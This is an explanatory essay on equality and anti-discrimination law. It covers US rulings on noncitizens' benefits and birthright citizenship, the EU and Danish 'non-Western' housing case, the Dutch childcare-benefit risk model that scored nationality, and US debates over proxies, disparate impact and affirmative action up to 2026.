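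Carmen Richardson came lawfully from Mexico to Arizona in 1956 and later became disabled. Arizona refused her welfare payments because it required noncitizens to have lived in the country for fifteen years. In *Graham v. Richardson* (1971), the US Supreme Court struck down this rule and a Pennsylvania law that excluded noncitizens from a state-funded programme altogether. It treated noncitizens as a vulnerable minority and scrutinised state laws that single them out as closely as laws that classify people by race. Noncitizens cannot vote, so legislators have little to fear from them. The states said they wanted to save limited money for their own citizens. The Court replied that lawful residents also pay taxes and could be drafted into the army.

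Five years later, in *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), the Court unanimously let Congress impose a very similar restriction. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, offered a supplementary plan to noncitizens only if they were permanent residents and had lived in the country for five years. Santiago Diaz, a Cuban refugee over 65, had lived there for less than five years. The Court said that Congress regularly makes immigration rules that would be unacceptable if applied to citizens, and that it could reasonably make benefits depend on the character and length of a person's stay. It gave overnight visitors and illegal entrants as examples of noncitizens who could not claim a share of what the country provides for its own people.

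The rulings differ mainly because Congress made one rule and Arizona made the other. Congress decides who may enter the United States and on what terms, and it has to consider relations with foreign governments, so judges are reluctant to overrule it. Arizona has no immigration policy of its own to carry out, so for its purposes a lawful resident who came from Mexico is much like one who moved from Ohio. Congress's role in immigration is a good reason to let it make the decision, but a weaker reason to think that a sick person is owed less when the federal government, rather than a state, refuses help.

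Congress used this power widely in 1996. It made most new permanent residents wait five years for the main federal benefits that depend on income, and it barred people without legal status from most federal benefits. It also let states give benefits to people in the cleaner's position only by passing a new law that expressly says so. American law would therefore refuse her a federal housing benefit, and whether she could get a state one would depend on where she lived.

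States may also reserve some public jobs for citizens. In *Foley v. Connelie* (1978), the Court let New York hire only citizens as state troopers, because police officers exercise wide powers over the public. A police department could thus exclude all noncitizens, even though it had to justify a minimum height requirement under anti-discrimination law.

*Plyler v. Doe* (1982) concerned children without legal status. A 1975 Texas law withheld state money for their schooling and let districts refuse to enrol them, and the Tyler district began charging them $1,000 a year. Texas argued that people who had entered illegally were not "within its jurisdiction". All nine justices rejected that argument, since such people have to obey Texas law like anyone else, but they split five to four on whether the law was constitutional. The majority declined to treat people without legal status as a specially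 protected group, because adults had usually chosen to break the law, and it did not hold that education was a fundamental right. It still required Texas to have a substantial reason for the law, because the children had not chosen their status and denying them an education would put them at a disadvantage for life. Saving money was not enough. The dissenters thought the law unwise but within the state's power. This reasoning does little for the cleaner, who was an adult when she overstayed, but it would keep her child in school.

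Private employers are covered by a different law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by national origin. Cecilia Espinoza, a lawful resident and Mexican citizen, relied on it when a San Antonio clothing company that hired only citizens refused to hire her as a seamstress. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co.* (1973), the Court ruled against her by eight votes to one. It said that national origin means the country that a person or the person's ancestors came from, and that citizenship is a separate matter. The company's workforce illustrated the difference, since more than 96 percent of its San Antonio employees had Mexican ancestry. The federal government also required citizenship for many of its own jobs, and the justices doubted that Congress had meant to forbid this practice. They added that a citizenship rule would still be unlawful if an employer used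 it to keep out people of a particular origin. In 1986 Congress banned many employers from preferring citizens over certain lawful residents, so Espinoza's loss was partly the result of a gap in the statute that legislators could fill.

### Who is a citizen at birth

A rule that gives citizens more than noncitizens has to define who is a citizen. The Fourteenth Amendment's Citizenship Clause grants citizenship to everyone born or naturalized in the United States "and subject to the jurisdiction thereof". On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an order denying citizenship to children born in the country if the father was neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident and the mother was there unlawfully or only temporarily. Lower courts kept the order from taking effect, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship, blocks Trump executive order in landmark ruling*.

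On 30 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Barbara* that the order was unlawful, and five of the six justices in the majority held that it violated the Constitution. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the five that "jurisdiction" had its ordinary meaning, the power to govern people within a territory. A visitor who commits a crime can be tried for it, so a visitor is subject to American jurisdiction, and so is a baby born during the visit.

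Roberts also relied on history. Under English common law, a foreign mother could arrive, give birth and leave the next day, and her child would still be a British subject. There were narrow exceptions, such as for the children of ambassadors. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court had departed from this rule by holding that descendants of slaves could not be citizens. Roberts concluded that the Fourteenth Amendment restored the rule for everyone. The Court had already applied it in *United States v. Wong Kim Ark* (1898) to a man born in San Francisco to Chinese parents.

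Justice Brett Kavanaugh cast the sixth vote on a narrower ground. Congress had copied the amendment's words into a statute in 1940 and again in 1952, when everyone understood them as the Court had in 1898, so the president could not add exceptions by himself. But Kavanaugh thought Congress could. He argued that large-scale illegal immigration was unknown in 1868, and that the drafters would hardly have wanted to favour parents who broke immigration law over parents who followed it and had their children abroad while they waited.

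Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, argued that citizenship depended on domicile, a person's permanent legal home. A child takes its parents' domicile, so on his view the child of a temporary visitor belongs to the visitor's home country. Roberts answered that the word "domicile" appears in only one speech in the congressional debates on the clause, and that a domicile test would often be hard to apply. Justice Samuel Alito would have required sole allegiance to the United States. He relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which gave citizenship to people born in the country and "not subject to any foreign power", and he read the amendment to mean the same thing. A child who automatically became a national of another country would usually fail his test. Alito made an exception for children whose parents had done all they could to become Americans, which allowed him to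 accept the result in *Wong Kim Ark*. Roberts objected that this exception had no basis in Alito's own reading of the text.

Suppose that in her eighth year in the United States, the cleaner gave birth to a daughter whose father was also there without legal status. Under the majority's rule, the daughter is a citizen. Kavanaugh would agree until Congress changed the statute. Under Alito's test, she would probably not be a citizen if her parents' country automatically claimed her as one of its own. Thomas's domicile test is harder to apply, because her parents had no permission to stay but had made their home there. Gorsuch wrote separately that he doubted the order could exclude children in this position, JURIST reports. The justices were interpreting a text from 1868 rather than choosing the fairest rule, but their tests resemble the philosophers' answers. The majority asks whether the state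 governs the child, Thomas asks where the family's home is, and Alito asks whether the child belongs to the United States alone.

The ruling settled who is a citizen at birth, with a few remaining exceptions that include the children of accredited diplomats and people born in American Samoa (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down Trump's birthright citizenship executive order in landmark decision*). Congress cannot override it with an ordinary law, only with a constitutional amendment, which needs two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states (Congressional Research Service 2026, *Trump v. Barbara*). A later Court could also overrule it, and Coyle (2026), in *In birthright citizenship opinions, a major constitutional disagreement*, found it striking that four justices rejected the majority's reading of the Constitution.

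The decision did not settle what the country owes to people who are not citizens. The daughter can claim benefits as a citizen, but her mother's position has not changed. The Equal Protection Clause gives noncitizens some rights, although Roberts called citizenship "the right to have rights". Alito noted that the Citizenship Clause uses the phrase "subject to the jurisdiction" while the Equal Protection Clause uses "any person within its jurisdiction", and he presumed that they differ in scope. On that view, noncitizens would have a claim to equal protection even under a narrow rule about citizenship. *Diaz* still allows Congress to limit that claim severely in matters of welfare.

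Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's concurring opinion offers more to noncitizens. She read the whole amendment as a rejection of caste, written in universal terms to protect people other than the freed slaves. A judge who applied that reading to benefits might ask, much as Walzer did, whether long exclusion turns resident foreigners into a lower class. Only Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined that part of Jackson's opinion.

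### Nationality and ethnic origin in Europe

European Union law forbids discrimination by nationality, but only among citizens of the member states. A Portuguese electrician working in Rotterdam can generally demand the same treatment as a Dutch one, while a Brazilian colleague cannot rely on the same rule. The member states adopted it to help workers and businesses move around a common market, which explains why it covers only their own citizens.

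The European Union also ties rights to length of residence. Under a 2004 directive, a country may refuse social assistance to newly arrived EU citizens for their first three months if they are not working, and EU citizens normally gain permanent residence after five years of lawful residence. A 2003 directive, which does not bind every member state, allows people from outside the Union to gain long-term status after five years of lawful residence. They then receive equal treatment on many matters, though a country may limit their social assistance to core benefits. Neither directive would help the cleaner, because both count only lawful residence.

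The broader Race Equality Directive of 2000 protects everyone, including people from outside the Union, against discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in areas such as work and housing. But it does not cover different treatment based on nationality, according to training slides from ERA, the Academy of European Law. The exception lets governments run an immigration policy, which has to distinguish between nationals and foreigners. It also gives them a reason to describe a measure aimed at an ethnic group as a measure about foreigners.

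Denmark's public housing law raised the question of how far this exception extends. The law covers neighbourhoods with problems such as high unemployment, crime or low income. If "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half of the residents for five years, the neighbourhood becomes a "transformation area", formerly called a "hard ghetto area". It must then have a plan to reduce its share of public family housing by 2030, and some tenants may lose their leases. Tenants from Mjølnerparken in Copenhagen and Ringparken in Slagelse challenged the law. The European Database of Asylum Law's *CJEU* describes five sets of proceedings that reached the High Court of Eastern Denmark. That court asked the EU Court of Justice for guidance.

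*Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, shows that the definitions do not follow citizenship. People born in Denmark count as descendants if neither parent was both born in Denmark and a Danish national. A Danish citizen born in Copenhagen to naturalised parents from Turkey therefore counts towards the fifty percent, but a New Zealander who arrived last month does not, because the law classes New Zealand as Western, along with the EU states, Britain, the United States and a few others. This makes the law hard to defend as a simple distinction between Danes and foreigners.

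Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advised the judges, concluded that the law discriminates directly by ethnic origin. The judges, sitting as a Grand Chamber on 18 December 2025, did not fully adopt her opinion, although EU Law Analysis (2026) finds much of her reasoning in the judgment. They held that nationality or country of birth alone cannot establish ethnic origin, which depends on several factors, including language, religion and cultural background. But a government cannot avoid the directive merely by grouping many ethnic origins in one category. The Danish court may also judge the intentions of officials and legislators from the documents they wrote while preparing the law.

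The Danish court must decide whether "non-Western" really refers to ethnic origin, and whether residents of these areas face a greater risk of losing their homes than residents of equally poor areas with fewer immigrants. If both are true, the discrimination is direct, and the directive leaves almost no room to justify it. Otherwise the court must consider indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. Denmark could justify that by showing that the law serves social cohesion by proportionate means and respects tenants' homes. It would also have to explain why equally deprived areas where "non-Western" residents are a minority need no such plan. That will be difficult if the aim is to deal with unemployment and crime, which do as much damage in those areas.

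### The Dutch childcare benefits case

In the Netherlands, software distinguished citizens from noncitizens even though the law on benefits did not require it. About 583,000 Dutch households receive a government childcare benefit. A branch of the tax administration pays it in advance and checks many of the details later, which leaves the system open to fraud. From 2011, officials focused increasingly on catching fraudsters. Pressure to do so grew after criminals brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

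In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report on how the benefits office had used the nationality of people applying for childcare benefit. Since 2013 the office had run a risk classification model trained on past correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application with these examples on a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Each month staff checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand, and in principle every application above 0.8. They could not see which indicators had produced a score. A family selected for checking might have to send in documents and wait for its money.

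One of the indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. A scorecard from May 2018 assigned 8 points to one answer and −1 to the other, and the office's director confirmed that not being Dutch raised the estimated risk. Not being Dutch could produce a high score only in combination with other indicators. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens documented the indicator's use from March 2016 to October 2018, while the tax administration said it began in 2013. The office dropped the indicator because it no longer helped to predict errors.

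The scorecards show that the model treated a Dutch citizen who also held a Moroccan passport as Dutch, and that it ignored which country a foreign applicant came from. Accounts of the case often say instead that it penalised people with a second nationality, and a newsletter from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, listed second nationality among the model's indicators. The confusion is understandable, because the office had kept records of second nationalities that it did not need. The tax administration told the regulator in 2017 that it had no such data, but in January 2020 the office's systems still held such records for 110,000 Dutch citizens, including 3,400 who had applied for childcare benefit.

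Officials also used nationality outside the model when they looked for organised fraud. In July 2013 someone in the office requested monthly counts of applications by nationality, to spot any sudden increase in one group. When investigators suspected a childcare provider, they listed the nationalities of its customers, because they thought a very uniform group might point to an organised scheme. In two cases they requested data on every applicant of a particular nationality.

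The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the office had broken privacy law by holding Dutch citizens' second nationalities, using nationality in the model and using it in the search for organised fraud, none of which was necessary. The authority also found the last two practices discriminatory, because the distinction by nationality was out of proportion to its purpose. It did not find that the office had processed data about race or ethnic origin, because it considered nationality a legal status that gives at most a hint of someone's ethnic background. The judges in *Espinoza* and in the Danish case made a similar distinction, but the Dutch applicants did not need to show discrimination by ethnic origin, since an unjustified distinction by nationality was enough.

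Nationality was only part of a larger scandal. The office had wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters and often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a minor mistake, which left families with large debts. The national ombudsman criticised its methods as disproportionately harsh in 2017, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the regulator fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021 for its handling of nationality data.

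In April 2022, the Dutch tax office received a larger fine of €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022). An internal investigation found that managers had told staff to treat people's nationality and appearance as signs of risk (WTOP, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022).

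Dutch law already defined equality for the childcare benefit, covering foreigners who live in the country lawfully on the same terms as citizens. A Polish nurse registered in Rotterdam and her Dutch neighbour are entitled to the same amount if they have the same income and send their children to the same childcare centre for the same hours. But the model rated the nurse as the greater risk because she was not Dutch, so she was more likely to wait for her money while an official checked her papers. It had no indicator for lawful residence or registration with a municipality, the facts that would decide a foreigner's claim.

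The office could defend the model with a different version of equality, in which people who pose the same risk should face the same checks. If applications from noncitizens did contain more errors, checking them more often would find more mistakes for the same effort. But careful noncitizens would then be checked more often because of other noncitizens' mistakes, and the regulator did not accept that the benefit to the office justified this. The office also did not remove the indicator out of concern for fairness. If nationality had continued to predict errors, the model would presumably have kept using it.

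When the findings came out, the responsible minister, State Secretary Alexandra van Huffelen, told parliament that "Equal cases should be treated equally" (NL Times, *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020). The tax office could have said that its model met this standard, because it gave identical scores to applications with identical data. But the tax office scored the nurse and her neighbour differently, using a scorecard parliament had never voted on, even though they were equal cases under the law parliament had passed.

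## Affirmative action and rules against proxies

If the Dutch benefits office had deleted nationality from its risk model, it could have kept sorting applicants in much the same way by using something many noncitizens share, such as a recent move to the country. Such a criterion is a proxy, which stands in for a protected trait without mentioning it. A protected trait is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts decisions. In the United States, the dispute over proxies is closely tied to affirmative action, which means considering group membership in order to widen a disadvantaged group's access to places, jobs or contracts. Its supporters and opponents both say they want equality, but they disagree about how people should be equal.

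### Anticlassification and antisubordination

American anti-discrimination law has two main readings. Anticlassification forbids sorting people by race, whichever race benefits, and antisubordination forbids practices that keep a racial group in a lower position. A segregated school violates both. A scholarship reserved for Black students violates only anticlassification. If a job doesn't need a diploma but requires one, and the requirement excludes most Black applicants, it violates only antisubordination, because the requirement never mentions race.

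The American law professor Owen Fiss wrote the classic statement of antisubordination, *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause* (1976). Courts usually asked how well a classification fitted the government's purpose. Fiss thought this question worked badly for entrance exams, which classify people by score, and for preferential admissions, which looked under it like the same kind of wrong as segregation. He wanted judges to ask whether a practice worsens or prolongs the low position of a specially disadvantaged group. Such a group has a shared identity, a long history at the bottom of society and little political power. Black Americans were his main example. His test requires judges to rank groups and to notice when a group's position has changed. It is unclear how it applies to Asian Americans, many of whom could not become citizens until the 1940s or later, and who now win a large share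 of the places at some selective schools.

In 2003 Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel, law professors at Yale, questioned the common belief that anticlassification had won in the courts. Their paper *The American Civil Rights Tradition: Anticlassification or Antisubordination?* argues that somebody has to decide what counts as a classification, and that judges' answers have shifted with political conflicts over the status of groups. A case from Oneonta, New York, shows how much room judges have to decide this. In 1992 a woman told police that a young Black man with a cut on his hand had attacked her. Officers got a list of the Black men at the local college, questioned students on it, and then stopped more than two hundred nonwhite people in the town to look at their hands. A federal appeals court held that the officers had not classified anyone by race, because they were following a victim's description.

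Defenders of a colour-blind rule often cite Justice John Marshall Harlan, who dissented alone in 1896 when the Supreme Court approved segregated railway carriages. "Our constitution is color-blind," he wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Conservative Justices Extend ‘Colorblind Constitution’ Embrace*. In 2023 Justice Clarence Thomas defended the idea as the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment and argued that even laws meant to repair past discrimination may not take race into account.

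On this view, the right to equal treatment belongs to individuals. An applicant who loses a place because of his race gains nothing when someone else of his race wins one, and he probably had no part in the wrongs that the policy tries to repair. Defenders also distrust officials who say they are classifying people for good reasons. In 1943 the Supreme Court called distinctions based on ancestry "odious to a free people" while upholding a wartime curfew on Japanese Americans. Justice Samuel Alito repeated the phrase in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a case about voting districts. Another objection is that racial categories are crude. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, calls "Asian" and "Hispanic" overbroad and arbitrary, and objects to preferences that have no end date.

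The argument from distrust is the strongest of these, because people can accept it while agreeing that Black Americans are still at a disadvantage. But a ban on mentioning race does little to stop officials who can exclude people without mentioning it. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *Callais*, recalled that southern states got around the Fifteenth Amendment with literacy tests, poll taxes and exams in "good character". The number of Black registered voters in Louisiana fell from 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904. So even a strict defender of colour-blindness needs an anti-proxy rule, which forbids using a neutral criterion as a substitute for a protected trait.

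### What makes a criterion a proxy

Under one definition, a criterion is a proxy if someone chose it because it would sort people by the protected trait. The Supreme Court used this idea in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a case about a state that preferred military veterans for public jobs. More than 98 percent of the state's veterans were men, but the Court upheld the preference because legislators had adopted it in spite of its effect on women, not because of it. The definition covers a literacy test designed to stop Black people from voting, but motives are hard to prove, especially when a board has twelve members who voted for different reasons. Identical rules can also be lawful in one town and unlawful in the next if the towns adopted them for different reasons.

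Another definition depends on why a criterion is useful. In a 2020 article on proxy discrimination, the law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz defended a version in which a criterion is a proxy if it is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it tracks the protected trait. Suppose a bank uses postcodes to predict which borrowers will default. If postcodes predict nothing among white borrowers alone, and nothing among Black borrowers alone, they were useful only as an indicator of race. If they still predict defaults within each group, perhaps because a factory closed in one district, they carry information beyond race. This definition doesn't depend on anyone's motives, but the bank can run the check only if it knows its customers' race, and many criteria are useful both because they track the protected trait and for other reasons.

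The broadest definition of a proxy is any criterion that correlates with a protected trait. It is the easiest to apply, but it covers almost everything an employer might ask about, including height, education and work experience. Banning all of these would leave employers with little way to choose among applicants except by lottery. Laws therefore mostly treat correlation as a reason to investigate further.

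Rules against proxies can serve opposite aims. Some bar neutral criteria that exclude a disadvantaged group, such as a needless diploma requirement. Others bar neutral criteria chosen to admit more of the group, such as extra points for applicants from poor districts. Someone who cares about subordination will want only the first kind, while someone who objects to racial sorting has reason to want both, as long as the rules depend on intention.

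### An example with two hundred places

Suppose a city hires 200 apprentices from 1,000 applicants. Of the applicants, 600 are from group A and 400 are from group B, which local employers excluded for generations. If the city ranks everyone by exam score, it hires 160 from group A and 40 from group B. If it adds points for living in a poor district, where more of group B lives, it hires 132 and 68. If it ranks each group separately and takes the top fifth of each, it hires 120 and 80.

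Four federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Officials divide each group's selection rate by the highest group rate, and they generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. For the exam alone, the rates are 160/600, or 26.7 percent, and 40/400, or 10 percent, so the ratio is 0.375.

| Method | Hired from A and B | Selection rates | Ratio | Ban on classification | Intention-based proxy ban | Four-fifths rule |
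|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam score | 160 and 40 | 26.7% and 10% | 0.375 | Allowed | Allowed, unless the city chose the exam to keep B out | Below the line |
| Extra points for a poor district | 132 and 68 | 22% and 17% | 0.77 | Allowed | Depends on why the city added the points | Just below the line |
| Top fifth of each group | 120 and 80 | 20% and 20% | 1 | Forbidden | Does not apply, since the city uses race openly | Above the line |

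Even when the ratio is below 0.8, an employer may lawfully keep the exam and its results if it has good evidence that the exam measures something the job requires. The ratio is also a rough measure when numbers are small, since a single extra hire can change it a lot.

The middle method shows why the rules conflict. The city is two hires short of the line, since hiring 130 from group A and 70 from group B would give a ratio of 0.81, and it could close the gap by raising the number of points slightly. If officials choose the number by watching the ratio, they create evidence that they sought a racial result, which an intention-based ban forbids. The same number is lawful if they choose it because they think poor applicants' scores understate their ability.

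A ban on classification also forbids a method rather than a result. A lottery open to all 1,000 applicants would on average choose 120 from group A and 80 from group B without using anyone's race. But the city would lose whatever information the exam provides about who will be a good apprentice. The lottery might still violate a ban based on intention if the city chose it to get those numbers.

### From *Griggs* to *Ricci*

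In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the lower courts had found that the company did not intend to discriminate by requiring diplomas and test scores. The justices held that the requirements were unlawful anyway. They compared the requirements to the fable in which a host offers milk to a fox and a stork in a dish that only one of them can drink from. Employers may still use a test that measures ability to do the job, so a test's correlation with race does not by itself make it unlawful. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, with the compromise wording on business necessity.

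In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington police had failed a verbal test about four times as often as white applicants, but the Court held that the Constitution forbids only purposeful discrimination. Since then, public employers have had to follow both a statute that covers effects and a constitutional rule that covers purposes.

The two came into conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters exams for promotion. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates (58 percent) and 6 of 19 Black candidates (32 percent) passed, a ratio of 0.54. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued for discrimination and won, five to four. The majority held that an employer may discard results because of race only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking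 it would otherwise be liable. New Haven had a low ratio but little reason to think the exams were unrelated to the job.

Congress had already ruled out a simpler repair in 1991, when it barred employers from adjusting test scores or setting different pass marks by race. The city in the example would break that rule if it ranked the two groups' exam scores separately. Adding points for applicants from a poor district raises a harder question, because applicants in both groups would get them.

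Justice Antonin Scalia, writing only for himself in *Ricci*, thought the Court had only postponed "the evil day" when it would have to decide whether a law that makes employers look at the racial results of their exams is compatible with equal protection.

### Neutral admissions rules after *SFFA v. Harvard*

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ended the use of race as a factor in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The universities' aims, such as training future leaders, did not satisfy the strict scrutiny that courts apply to official racial classifications. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that, outside higher education, the Court's precedents had accepted only two purposes as compelling enough: preventing serious violence in prisons and repairing specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. He allowed universities to consider what applicants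 write about how race has affected their lives, but warned them not to use essays to rebuild the old system.

Roberts did not say whether a school may choose a neutral criterion in the hope of admitting more Black students. Justice Anthony Kennedy, whose vote decided a 2007 case about assigning students to schools, had thought school boards could pursue diversity in this way, for example by considering the racial make-up of neighbourhoods when choosing where to build schools.

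In 2020 the school board of Fairfax County, Virginia, changed admissions at Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, one of the most selective public schools in the country. It dropped the entrance exam, guaranteed places to the top 1.5 percent of pupils at each middle school, and gave credit for circumstances such as poverty. The Asian American share of offers fell from about 73 percent to 54 percent. A group of parents, the Coalition for TJ, sued. In 2023 a federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, ruled against them by two votes to one. The majority found no intention to harm Asian Americans and no disparate impact on them, because they made up about 49 percent of applicants and received 54 percent of offers.

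The dispute was partly about what to compare the new results with. In the city example, group A makes up 60 percent of applicants, and its share of the places falls from 80 percent under the exam to 66 percent with the extra points. That is a loss compared with the old system, but it is still more than group A's share of the applicant pool. The Fourth Circuit's majority worried that using the old results as the standard would turn them into a permanent quota. Using the applicant pool as the standard also has a defect, because it ignores how well each group's applicants are prepared. A school could deliberately cut a high-scoring group down to its share of applicants and show no disparate impact by that standard.

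The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024. Alito, joined by Thomas, dissented, arguing that a school could now deliberately discriminate against any group that was doing well, as long as it did not go too far.

In July 2025 the Justice Department took the parents' side in guidance for organisations that receive federal money. It warned them against "unlawful proxies", which it described as neutral criteria that stand in for race or sex. In its view, a criterion is unlawful if an organisation chooses it because it correlates with a protected trait, or uses it to help or harm a group. The examples included asking job applicants about their "lived experience" and recruiting in places chosen mainly for their racial composition. It would treat a scholarship for "underserved" areas as unlawful if the sponsors wanted to raise one racial group's share, but would accept a scholarship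 based on financial hardship if they had no such goal.

The guidance thus described proxies by their function but mostly judged them by intention. It presented its recommendations as suggestions, although an organisation that ignored them might have to defend its federal funding. A cautious university therefore has a reason to drop a programme for poor districts even if it adopted the programme to help poor students, because it may not be able to prove the motives of everyone involved.

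### Voting districts in 2026

The Supreme Court next dealt with neutral criteria and racial results in voting law. After the 2020 census, Louisiana drew a map with one majority-Black district out of six. A federal judge found that the map probably violated section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which Congress had amended in 1982 to cover rules that result in unequal opportunity to elect representatives. The state then drew a second majority-Black district, which stretched about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge, and other voters sued because the state had used race to draw it.

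On 29 April 2026, in *Callais*, the Court struck down the new map by six votes to three. Alito wrote that a state is liable under section 2 only when the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Since the first map had not violated the Act, the state had no compelling reason to use race in drawing the second.

His opinion proposes a test for a hidden racial purpose. Legislators usually draw maps by computer, so one can imagine an algorithm given all the criteria they may use, such as equal populations, compact districts, protection of incumbents and even advantage for one party. A minority voter is entitled to whatever chance of electing a preferred candidate these criteria happen to produce. If the algorithm generates many maps with majority-minority districts, and the state rejects all of them without a legitimate reason, the inference of a racial motive is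 strong. The test compares a map with what neutral methods would have produced, so judges do not have to determine directly what legislators were thinking.

Much depends on which criteria go into the algorithm. Black voters in Louisiana mostly support Democrats, and the state may lawfully draw districts to help Republicans. Challengers must offer a map that serves the state's political goals equally well, may not use race in drawing it, and must show racial voting patterns that party loyalty cannot explain. Kagan replied that Congress rejected an intention test in 1982 because rules that did not mention race had long kept Black citizens from voting. She argued that a legislature can now split up a Black community for partisan reasons, and its voters will have almost no way to win.

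Alabama's map soon showed how hard the new standard was to meet. In 2023 the Supreme Court had found that the state's earlier map, with one majority-Black district, probably violated section 2. The legislature's next map also lacked a second district where Black voters could elect their preferred candidate. After an eleven-day trial, a federal court found that this was deliberate, because legislators had written districting criteria that made such a district mathematically impossible. On 2 June 2026, in *Allen v. Milligan* (2026), a Supreme Court majority let Alabama use the map while the case continued. The majority said that the lower court should have presumed good faith, and that the challengers' map was worse at keeping the Gulf Coast together and protecting incumbents. The order is provisional, but it refers to "our colorblind Constitution" as an established fact.

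The voting cases make it hard to prove that officials used a neutral criterion as a proxy. A challenger loses if party politics could explain a district as well as race could. The same standard would protect a school board that could cite poverty as its reason for changing an admissions rule. Opponents can answer that some boards openly discussed racial balance, which is better evidence of purpose than a statistical pattern. But Alabama's trial also produced evidence about what legislators had said and done, and the Supreme Court found it insufficient.

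### The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion and its critics

A week after the Alabama order, on 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel applied the reasoning of *Callais* to employment. It told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the agency's reading of disparate impact was unconstitutional. The Office argued that nearly every job qualification affects some groups more than others, so employers who fear a suit will make decisions by race until their totals for each group look safe. In the Office's view, the government would then be pressing employers to do what the Constitution forbids it to do itself.

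The Office tried to save the statute by reading it narrowly:

- An employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and diploma requirements presumptively pass.
- People who sue must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity.
- They must also identify an alternative that has less disparate impact and works equally well, taking its cost into account.

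On this reading, disparate impact is a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. Rejected applicants from group B would almost certainly lose a challenge to the city's exam, despite the ratio of 0.375. Under the 1978 guidelines, by contrast, the city would normally have to produce a study showing that the exam predicts performance or reflects the work. The Office reasonably objects to the paperwork, since it counted 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study.

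*Griggs* is hard to fit into this account, because the Office presumes that diploma requirements are lawful and *Griggs* struck one down. The Office replies that the case involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination. Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced the new test on the day Title VII took effect. The company may well have discriminated intentionally, but the justices accepted the finding that it had no discriminatory intent and ruled against it anyway.

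Former EEOC leaders, including past chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, answered the Office on 1 July. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives their objections. They argue that since 1964 Title VII has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which does not sound like a rule about motives. They also say the Office relied heavily on Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and gave no evidence that the usual reading pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Finally, they consider disparate impact one of the few rules that make employers check whether hiring software excludes people without good reason.

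The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson accuse the Office of misdescribing how disparate impact cases are proved, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) supports the critics on quotas. In that case, the Supreme Court held that an employer with a discriminatory exam could not defend itself by promoting enough Black candidates later in the process to balance the totals. A quota therefore does not reliably protect an employer from claims by the people the exam eliminated, although federal agencies have usually not pursued employers whose totals were balanced.

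The Office is right about the incentive, as the city's two missing hires show. But its solution leaves the doctrine with very little effect. A separate provision of Title VII already bans intentional discrimination, and the Office's lenient standard for employers resembles the one that civil rights groups asked Congress to reject in 1991.

### Who has to follow what

The Office's opinion guides federal officials, but it does not amend Title VII or bind any court. Workers can still sue employers under the statute, whatever the government's view, and state agencies can enforce their own laws, some of which go further than Title VII. Husch Blackwell warns its clients that an employer who adopts an untested exam because the Office approves of it may still lose in court.

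On 30 June 2026 the EEOC withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action, along with the related section of its compliance manual. In these documents the agency had told employers that they could adopt temporary, flexible plans to correct past discrimination or open up traditionally segregated jobs. Title VII protects employers that rely in good faith on the agency's written interpretations, so the withdrawal makes new plans riskier. The withdrawal does not overturn *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), in which the Supreme Court let a private company reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers. Only the Court or Congress can do that, and many lawyers doubt that the present Court would decide *Weber* the same way.

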